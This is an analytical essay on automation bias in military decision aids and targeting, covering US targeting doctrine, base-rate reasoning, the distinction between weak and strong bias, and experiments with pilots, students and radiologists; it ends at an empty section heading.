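# Automation bias and the limits of checklists in high-consequence military decisions

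## Decision aids, checklists and the path to a military decision

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more briefly as over-reliance on an automated system. It matters in military work because computers now help staffs identify aircraft, choose targets and judge whether a missile warning is real, and some of those judgements kill people within minutes. Armed forces use checklists and required procedures to guard against mistakes in these decisions, but they may not catch a machine's error, and they may do nothing to stop a person from dismissing a machine that is right.

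### Decision aids and checklists

A decision aid is a system that informs, classifies, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. The simplest kind only displays data. A radar console, for example, shows the position, height and speed of each aircraft, and the operator works out what it is. Other aids recommend. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual of US joint targeting doctrine, describes software for "weaponeering", which means matching a weapon to a target. The program uses approved data on weapons, their accuracy and the conditions of delivery to find the best pairing, which a planner can accept or reject. The most automated systems act unless a person vetoes the action. The US Army's Patriot air-defence battery has an automatic mode in which it fires at what it has classed as a threat unless the operator stops it.

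Engineers often use a ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. On the lowest step the person does everything. Further up, the machine offers a set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. One step higher, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. On the top steps it acts first and reports afterwards, or not at all. The biggest change is between approval and veto, because a machine that needs approval holds fire when the operator is too distracted or unsure to respond, while one that can only be vetoed launches the missile.

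A checklist is a fixed list of actions to take or conditions to confirm, usually in order. A routine checklist covers normal work, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, and the crew runs it every time. A non-normal checklist covers a fault or emergency, such as an engine fire, and the crew turns to it only after someone has identified the problem. Targeting also uses checklists, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) includes a sample. The whole US targeting process works rather like a long routine checklist, with many people each responsible for a few lines.

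### From database entry to strike

A strike on a fixed site usually begins with a record in a database, long before any commander considers the strike. In the 2018 doctrine, that database is the Modernized Integrated Database, the Defense Department's authoritative store of intelligence on installations, forces and equipment around the world. Its contents replicate continuously between hundreds of nodes on several networks, so corrections and mistakes both reach everyone who uses it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, only accounts with the right producer code can create, update or delete records in the controlled part of the database. An analyst without that code who notices an outdated entry has to send a change request to the organisation responsible for it.

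The doctrine divides the work that follows into six phases, which may overlap. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop and prioritise targets, and planners analyse which weapons or other means could affect them. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results.

Target development starts with the adversary's systems. Targeteers, the specialists who do this work, might ask which radar sites, airfields or fuel stores keep an air-defence network running. They then develop each target in three stages (basic, intermediate and advanced), each requiring a minimum set of data. The results go into an electronic target folder, a set of web pages that draws on the central databases. For a precision weapon, the folder also needs an aimpoint, a three-dimensional position that a certified analyst has measured.

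Vetting is a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. It is optional, and intelligence agencies carry it out at the commander's request. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve civilian as well as military purposes. They advise against vetting every target, arguing that this would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. That is a fair argument given how scarce analysts are, but it means that somebody must already suspect a record before it is vetted. The agencies' findings clarify the risk and uncertainty but are not binding, and the commander keeps the authority to strike.

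Vetting checks what a target is, while validation checks whether attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. A board or similar body normally validates targets. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them. A separate no-strike list names hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. The doctrine describes validation as a step for "vetted" targets, although its own rule leaves many targets unvetted.

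As planning proceeds, military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise at all levels of command and review both the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them. The law allows attacks only on military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school becomes a military objective if enemy troops take up position inside it and may cease to be one when they leave, so a lawful classification holds only for the circumstances at the time. *When Intelligence Fails*, a 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, explains that planners must also do everything feasible to verify the target. What counts as feasible varies with the time and resources available. If doubt remains about a place that normally serves civilians, the law presumes that it is civilian.

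The next step is to estimate civilian harm, which the military calls collateral damage estimation. Trained and certified staff follow a repeatable method to estimate the casualties expected from each weapon under consideration. The lawyer and the commander need this figure because the law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should decide on the numbers alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate also depends on the description of the target and its surroundings, so if the folder describes an occupied building as empty, the estimate will be too low even when staff apply the method correctly.

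The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. This is the formal human decision, and it usually covers the list as a whole. By then, targeteers have condensed each folder into a target brief and planners have built a plan from the briefs. The commander normally hears a summary of that plan. The lawyer, the estimator and the commander bring different expertise to the target, but they may all be relying on the same original entry.

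Once the orders go out, units check that the target is still where the plan puts it and still worth attacking. The law requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Damage assessment follows in three reports. The first, due one or two hours after information arrives, gives an initial assessment of whether the strike hit, usually from a single source. It can record a direct hit even when the strike hit the wrong thing. The second, due in four to six hours, combines sources and estimates whether the target can still function. The third, produced daily, covers the wider system to which the target belonged.

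### Deliberate and dynamic targets

Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about and plan for in advance, whether they schedule the attack for a set hour or hold it ready on call. Dynamic targeting covers those that come up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Some of these are entirely unexpected, while others are known sites that the plan left out and that events have made urgent or newly accessible. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with moving, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets and a building can become a dynamic target overnight.

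Dynamic targeting has its own sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's exact location and confirming its identity. The fourth step, "target", includes validation, the legal check and the estimate of civilian harm, though some of this work can be done during the earlier steps. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete every step from find to engage by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same diligence as for deliberate targets but accept that the staff may know less about a dynamic target before the strike.

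They also regard automation as even more important here, because information has to move faster. Automation therefore does the most work where people have the least time to check it. The same manual warns targeteers against relying on automation for expertise they should have themselves. For example, a system that pulls in weather data automatically may give a planner expired figures that no forecaster has reviewed. In 2018 many parts of the process ran on software, but no single tool covered all of it. The US military's main platform for this purpose is now Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to support targeting and planning.

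### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Any aid that sorts things into "threat" and "not a threat" can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, which they do by changing how much evidence the aid needs before it raises an alert, but they cannot eliminate both with the same sensors and software.

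How much an operator should trust an alert also depends on the base rate, the proportion of real threats among the things the aid examines. Suppose an air-defence aid examines 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. It flags nine in ten of the hostile aircraft and one in ten of the harmless ones.

| | Aid gives an alert | Aid gives no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile aircraft | 9 | 1 (miss) |
| 990 harmless aircraft | 99 (false alarms) | 891 |

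An aid that correctly classifies 90% of both hostile and non-hostile aircraft can still give mostly false alerts when few aircraft are hostile. If 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, it gives 108 alerts, of which only 9, or one in twelve, are real. If 500 are hostile, the same aid gives 450 true alerts and 50 false ones, so nine in ten are real.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A device that labelled every aircraft harmless would score 99 per cent on the first group, against 90 per cent for the aid, but would miss every attacker. The absence of an alert is good evidence that an aircraft is harmless, since only one of the 892 aircraft the aid does not flag is hostile, though that one could sink the ship. An operator who treats each alert as proof will fire on harmless aircraft, and one who has seen eleven false alarms may dismiss the twelfth alert.

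### What makes these decisions hard

High-consequence military decisions add several difficulties to the uncertain alerts and tired operators common in civilian work. The first is lack of time. A crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds, and a staff chasing a target that is about to move may have minutes. Time pressure, workload and stress can strengthen automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues note that such factors can also weaken it.

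The events that matter most are also rare. An officer who watches for a nuclear attack may spend a whole career seeing only drills and false alarms. Because the base rate is close to zero, almost any alert is probably false. Officers also get little practice at recognising a real attack, and testers have few real cases to use.

Unlike weather forecasters, military users of decision aids also face an adversary who wants the aid to be wrong. Armies hide equipment, build decoys, control their radio and radar emissions and place military assets among civilians. After a strike, they may make the damage look lighter or heavier than it is. An aid's past accuracy against an enemy may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform once that enemy has learned which signs it relies on.

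Feedback on a strike comes late or never. A doctor often learns within days whether a diagnosis was right, but a staff that strikes a building in hostile territory may never get anyone inside to check. When no information comes back, analysts usually leave the assessment blank or mark it "unknown". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also let them enter a prediction as a placeholder, based on how such weapons have performed before, and refine it as reports arrive. The prediction is useful to a commander who needs a picture of the campaign today, but it is nearly useless for learning whether the targeting was sound, because it reflects the weapon's reliability and not the accuracy of the target folder.

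The harm from a mistaken strike is irreversible. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the Pentagon's warning, set in bold type in its targeting standards, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, bring "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The people in a wrongly chosen building suffer first. But a rule of always doubting the machine would only change who dies, because holding fire can be just as final if the aircraft really was hostile or the missile really was on its way.

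## What automation bias is and how it differs from reasonable trust

If constant doubt can also kill people, "automation bias" has to mean something narrower than trusting a machine that turned out to be wrong. Psychologists introduced the term to describe a particular shortcut in how people gather evidence before they decide.

### Origin of the term

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the phrase "automation bias" in 1996, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001). They described it as using the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot might read a message that engine 1 is on fire and shut it down without looking at the engine gauges. Most of the time the message is correct, so the shortcut saves effort and does no harm.

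Mosier and Skitka suggested three reasons why people might rely on a machine too much. They may be saving mental effort, they may regard the computer as an authority, or they may feel that it shares responsibility for the task and so make less effort, as people do when they work in a group. Dzindolet and colleagues use "automation bias" only for the first of these and treat the other two as separate causes of over-reliance, but later writers have mostly used the term more loosely.

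*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of work with Mosier, defines two kinds of error that the shortcut leads to. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, a pilot on autopilot may let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contrary signs from other sources.

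That definition of a commission error covers both failing to look at other evidence and weighing it badly, and Skitka tried to find out which was at work. In one study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how often the computer and the gauges were right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time). On average they favoured neither source, and when one was more reliable, most of them followed it. Skitka concluded that people weigh the other evidence sensibly when they see it, and commit these errors because they fail to look at it.

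In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing. The students leaned towards action, whether the advice to act came from the computer or the gauges. An aid that proposes targets mostly recommends action, so some apparent trust in the machine may be a preference for doing something. The students also had written information about how reliable each source was, which a radar operator does not have.

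### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, someone acts on an aid's output, or on the absence of output, without checking available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they consider that evidence and still follow the aid. The weak form fits Mosier and Skitka's idea of automation bias as a shortcut, while the strong form suggests too much trust in the machine.

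Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role demands could, with effort, recognise the contradiction. They exclude evidence that bad design or an unreasonable workload puts out of practical reach. If two pilots follow the same wrong navigation instruction but only one has instruments that visibly contradict it, only that pilot shows automation bias.

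Weak and strong bias are also different moral failures. Weak bias is negligence, because the operator had the means to know better and a duty to use them, and other people bore the risk. In strong bias, the operator has considered the evidence and then deferred to the system, which Jovchevski and colleagues regard as a failure of a separate duty. A person is kept in a decision to kill so that someone judges whether this particular act is justified, and an operator who can only say that the system has usually been right has not made that judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues even call such an error more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the human check was supposed to provide that judgment.

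This draws too sharp a line between reasons about the case and reasons about the machine. If an aid has a good record on aircraft like the one on the screen, its classification is itself evidence about that aircraft. The operator owes it to the people on board to weigh that classification against all the other evidence. The paper accepts that deferring can be rational, especially where a machine clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify.

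Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who abandons a judgement for the machine's can show strong bias even if they had little confidence in that judgement. Sceptics may doubt that strong bias exists, because deferring to the machine may be sensible for someone with little confidence. In the paper's example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though without much confidence. The officer knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such applicants, but follows its "high risk" label anyway because the software has generally been accurate. Low confidence does not excuse this, since the officer had a specific reason to distrust the software on this applicant.

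The experimental evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues cite is more mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But the experts deferred to the AI in all 67 cases, and deferring isn't biased just because the AI's answer turns out to be wrong. The overall pattern is better evidence of bias, because switching made estimates worse more often than it improved them, although that also depends on how often the AI erred on the test images.

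Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) ran a trust game in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's past choices. Among those who had judged the player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received no advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Similar advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Participants were giving weight to the AI label itself, even though the advice contradicted the record they had just read.

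### Complacency, aversion and obedience

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers usually detect it when people notice fewer malfunctions in an automated task than when they do the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when someone has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

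Parasuraman and Manzey argued that researchers had wrongly treated complacency and automation bias as unrelated, and they traced both to how people allocate attention and to overtrust. The two overlap most in omission errors, such as when an operator stops watching the altimeter and misses a drift in altitude. Automation bias can occur without complacency when an operator has a single task and a single recommendation. There may be nothing to monitor, but the operator can still accept the recommendation without opening the file behind it. In a review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks of this kind, such as reading scans for cancer.

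Algorithm aversion means rejecting an aid's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Dzindolet and colleagues use the older words "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance, and measure both against a rational decision maker who relies on the aid whenever that maximises gains or minimises losses. The same kind of person can make either mistake. In their experiments, students looking for a camouflaged soldier in photographs over-relied on an aid that answered before they did, and under-relied on one that answered after they had committed to an answer. The comparison is rough because the second group showed their distrust differently, by refusing to let the aid's score determine their pay.

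*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that someone who trusts a machine too much will rarely reject it, but someone who does not trust it too much may or may not be averse to it. Training that makes officers more suspicious could therefore reduce excessive trust but leave aversion unchanged or make it worse.

Obedience also differs from automation bias, because a person may obey a machine without trusting it at all. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably but preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the advice of NarxCare, an American prescription-monitoring system, may be labelled overprescribers and could even lose their licences. A staff officer who had to justify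 in writing every target they rejected, but none they accepted, would face similar pressure.

If standing procedures tell staff to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues blame the senior organisation that wrote the procedures. Warning the operators about automation bias would do little good, since they are doing what they were told. Following such procedures can still turn into automation bias over time, because people who never have to exercise their own judgement get worse at it and may come to believe that the machine deserves the deference they were ordered to give it.

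### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

For their experiment on identifying aircraft, Kahn and colleagues sorted responses to an aid into four groups.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table is useful because it counts both kinds of mistake, but its labels depend on who turned out to be right. A person who follows wrong advice for excellent reasons is still counted as showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. They also acknowledge that people in the "algorithm aversion" cell may have had nothing against the algorithm and simply felt sure of their first answer. The table also omits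 omission errors, since every round they counted included a recommendation.

The percentages in such a table can also understate automation bias. If an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the operator follows it in 50 of those 100, the "automation bias" cell holds 5% of all cases but half of the cases in which bias was possible. Kahn and colleagues report each cell as a share of all the trials they counted, so the bias figure for a very accurate aid would be small no matter how readily its users trusted it.

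A simple calculation shows why the outcome alone proves so little. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and an aid 90%, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent, meaning that one is no more likely to err when the other does. Over 1,000 cases the results would be:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 720 | 80 |
| Operator wrong | 180 | 20 |

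The operator and the aid disagree in 260 cases, and the aid is right in 180 of them, or about 69%. If the operator knows nothing else about the case, following the aid is sensible, even though it will be wrong in about 31% of disagreements. An operator who always follows the aid makes 100 errors in total, compared with 200 for one who never does.

An investigator who later examined only the 80 bad disagreements would find that the operator had the correct answer each time and gave it up for the machine's wrong one. Every case would look like strong automation bias, even though the habit of deferring to the machine had halved the number of mistakes.

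The 69% is only an average, and an operator usually knows more about a particular case. Take the earlier group of 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile, and assume that the operator and the aid each err equally often on hostile and harmless aircraft. The aid will label an aircraft hostile when the operator thinks it harmless in about 81 cases, and only about 2 of those aircraft will be hostile. When the aid labels an aircraft harmless and the operator thinks it hostile, the aid is almost always right. Trusting the more accurate party is therefore a good rule overall, but it is terrible for deciding whether to shoot at an aircraft in mostly civilian airspace.

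Further evidence can also reverse the odds. The average case might include an instrument that is right 95% of the time and errs independently of both the operator and the aid. If its reading supports the operator's judgment, the chance that the aid is right falls from 69% to about 11%. An operator who could have read the instrument in time but neglected to shows weak automation bias. One who read it, had no particular reason to doubt it, and still followed the aid shows the strong form.

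To establish bias, an investigator has to reconstruct what the operator could have seen and how long it would have taken, and then find out whether the operator looked. This includes cases that ended well, because someone who never checks is biased even when the outcomes happen to be good. Over many cases, a telling sign is trust that stays the same as the aid's errors accumulate. Experimenters can test for bias more directly by giving people the same events with and without an aid. Skitka did this and found that students with an aid missed more of the events it had failed to announce than students who had no aid, a difference that is hard to explain by ordinary inattention.

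### Three hard cases

An operator with no means of checking an aid cannot show automation bias in that decision, even if it ends badly. If the aid is usually right, following it may be the best choice available, and any fault lies with whoever fielded it without a way to verify it. This applies only if the operator has no means of checking at all, including memory. An operator who has watched the aid misclassify the same type of aircraft all week remembers contrary evidence, even without a second instrument.

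An operator's responsibility to check a system's advice depends on which checks the available time allows. Participants in the aircraft experiment had seven or ten seconds, which was enough to compare the shape of a wing or tail with a guide but would not be enough to ask an intelligence agency whether a building was still in military use. The operator is responsible for making the quick check, and the commander is responsible for setting a timetable too short for the slower one. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make experts defer to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

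The war in Gaza produced a disputed example of automation bias. Journalists reported that Israeli analysts spent only seconds on each target generated by Lavender, an AI system that lists suspected combatants. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no real time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably mistaken and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, people above the analysts made the important decision, and calling it automation bias would wrongly blame the analysts.

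The hardest of these cases is the operator who checks the aid against its own data. Suppose an aid labels a building a barracks, and the analyst checks a map that has the same label because both draw on one database entry. The map adds no evidence that the aid is right. If the analyst knew about the shared source and had a recent photograph available, this is still weak automation bias, despite the check. If the system presented the map as separate confirmation, the analyst made a reasonable mistake, and the display's designers are at fault.

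## Experiments on over-trust, with civilians and with military cadets

Experiments give the clearest evidence of over-trust because the experimenter decides what participants can see and when the aid will be wrong, and can test a second group on the same events without the aid. An investigator looking back at a bad strike has to work out what the operator could have seen. However, most participants in the experiments were civilians, and their mistakes hurt nobody.

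### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published what the trade publication Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed each waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students also had a monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that announced these events and gave instructions.

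The researchers built 100 events into the flights and made the aid fail on 12 of them. It gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always right, so checking the instruments would have exposed every failure. Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

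Aviation Today thought the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. It did not mention that the aid had also made the students better at the task as a whole. Skitka's averages give the number of events that each group handled correctly:

| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
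| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six. On average, it added about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which it was right and removed about 0.52 for each event on which it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five, provided that students still trusted it as much. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is reasonable for button presses in a student experiment but not for an air-defence crew. By this measure, an aid that halved the crew's late radio calls but added one mistaken launch could still count as an improvement.

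Mosier's group also tested professional pilots, in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. On a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system reported a false engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

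Some of this may have been sensible, since an engine-fire message in a simulator usually means that an instructor has programmed an engine fire, and pilots know it. But they failed to meet a standard that they themselves endorsed. When the researchers asked them how they had decided, pilots also tended to remember seeing the other signs of fire, which had never appeared. Perhaps they expected those signs so strongly that they believed they saw them, or perhaps they assumed afterwards that they must have checked. Either way, an operator can sincerely but wrongly report having confirmed an alert, so an inquiry needs recordings of what was on the screen as well as interviews.

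### Why people stop checking

Skitka's student data only partly support the idea that people stop checking to save effort. The aided students did not report working less hard, and they were no better at the joystick task, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not go into steering. They may have saved effort without noticing, or they may have been as busy as the others but waited for the aid to show them where to look.

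The aid announced 94% of events, but the students put the figure at about 81%. If they had obeyed the aid because they saw it as an authority, one would expect them to have overrated it. They also knew that the gauges were perfect. A person can evidently regard a machine as fallible, have a better source nearby, and still do what the machine recommends. The trust-game result, in which advice labelled as AI-generated swayed people and the same kind of advice from an expert did not, is better evidence than the cockpit data that people follow machines because they see them as authorities.

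The idea that people share responsibility with the machine has more support. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. A computer may have the same effect as a colleague. Among the aided students, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy also tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission.

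Those figures come from 39 people who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves. The pilots give some independent support, since those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But performance did not change significantly when the experimenters tried to create that feeling by holding pilots to account, so the pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful people.

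A table in Skitka's report shows that the more wrong instructions a student thought the aid had given, the fewer errors that student made, with correlations of -0.35 for omission errors and -0.44 for commission errors. This is what one would expect if noticing an aid's mistakes makes people more watchful. The report nevertheless concludes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls its overall results contradictory. The correlations in the table remove most of that contradiction.

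These explanations all assume that the operator fails to look, but people can also look at the evidence without taking it in. The clearest case comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

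| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a correct suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These doctors could hardly have graded the mammogram without looking at it, so the wrong suggestion seems to have changed how they interpreted the image. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions right. The size of the effect depends on the experiment's design. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the readers had just seen ten correct ones in a row.

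This seems to conflict with Skitka's engine scenario, in which students weighed the computer and the gauges sensibly once they could see both. The difference probably lies in the evidence. Skitka told the students plainly that the gauges showed a failing engine, and gave a percentage for how often the gauges were right. A mammogram shows a faint patch that may or may not be a tumour, so a suggestion can influence what the reader sees. Military operators deal with both kinds of evidence. An altitude reading is like the gauge, and getting the operator to look at it may be enough. A satellite image of a building is more like the mammogram, and reading the word "barracks" before opening it may lead an analyst to see one.

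### Reliable aids and difficult checks

A more reliable aid can make its users less watchful. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments on automation bias, mostly from aviation and medicine. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that people consistently made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The steady aid was more accurate on average and also gave its users fewer periods of obvious failure to learn from, and either difference could explain the loss of vigilance.

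Some loss of vigilance is reasonable. A check is worth making when the chance that it catches an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, outweighs the effort of checking. If a check takes one minute and an undetected error causes an hour of extra work, checking saves time only when the aid is wrong more than once in 60 cases. A clerk who stops checking an aid that errs once in 1,000 cases is therefore behaving sensibly. For a missile launch, the harm is so large that even a tiny chance of error justifies a minute's work, if a minute is available. But attention seems to depend on how often checks find something, and a person who has confirmed 999 correct answers gets little practice at finding the one that is wrong.

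Whether a more accurate aid reduces the total number of errors depends on how much less vigilant its operators become. Suppose an aid errs 100 times in 1,000 cases and its operators catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. An improved version errs only 10 times, but its operators have relaxed and catch one error in five, so eight get through. That is an improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the aid's own errors. If the new version errs 30 times and operators relax just as much, 24 errors get through, more than with the original aid. A buyer who looks only at the aid's accuracy would choose the new version in both cases.

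It also matters how hard an aid is to check. Lyell and Coiera call the work needed to establish whether an aid is right "verification complexity". Reading one gauge is simple, while comparing a new prescription against a patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function is complex. When they found automation bias in people doing a single diagnostic task, the task typically needed complex checks, and they linked the bias to mental load in general. They also warned that few of the studies they reviewed had tested, as Skitka did, whether people made significantly more errors with an aid than without one.

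An experiment on computerised prescribing gave this account mixed support. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software raised no alert, and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. However, interruptions and greater task complexity had no effect on either error. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing mistakes, so the software was dangerous mainly when it failed, as in Skitka's cockpit experiment. Another prescribing experiment tracked how participants checked prescriptions. Fewer people opened the relevant drug references when the software gave incorrect advice than when they had no software, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. This is direct evidence for the simplest explanation, that people with an aid check less and make errors as a result.

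Much of targeting is more like the prescribing task than the gauge task. To find out whether a building is still in military use, an analyst may have to compare images from several dates, find out who last updated the record and ask another organisation for help. If the prescribing result carries over to targeting, having these sources available will not prevent mistakes unless analysts use them.

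### Experts who give good advice too little weight

Over-trust is only part of what experiments have found. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions in turn: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

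The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them should have gained from its advice, but on average they did not. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's figures, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", which means giving the machine's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. Automation neglect becomes algorithm aversion when it leads someone to reject the better advice.

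The AI's advice made some diagnoses worse, especially when the AI was unsure or the radiologist had been confident. Giving good advice too little weight can't explain this, because even a small amount of useful information should help a little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to a second mistake, which is that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

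Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The AI then flags the disease with evidence of the same strength. If that evidence were independent of the shadow, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI is responding only to the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still about 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will diagnose a disease that the patient probably does not have.

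Targeting staff can make the same mistake of double counting when an analyst and an aid study the same image, or when a map and an aid rely on the same database entry. Telling staff to trust the aid more would correct their neglect of it but make the double counting worse.

The two radiology experiments measured different things, which helps explain why one group deferred to the machine and the other gave its advice too little weight. Dratsch and colleagues looked at cases where the suggestion was wrong and found that it made readers much less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight readers gave a real AI's advice across all cases, right and wrong. Someone can give an aid too little weight on average and still follow it into particular errors. The form of the advice also differed. A single suggested grade is easy to adopt whole, while a probability of 60% leaves more for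 the reader to decide.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals would usually do better to give each X-ray to either a doctor or the AI alone than to have a doctor use the AI. This is awkward for armed forces, which generally promise that a person will make the decision with the machine's help.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

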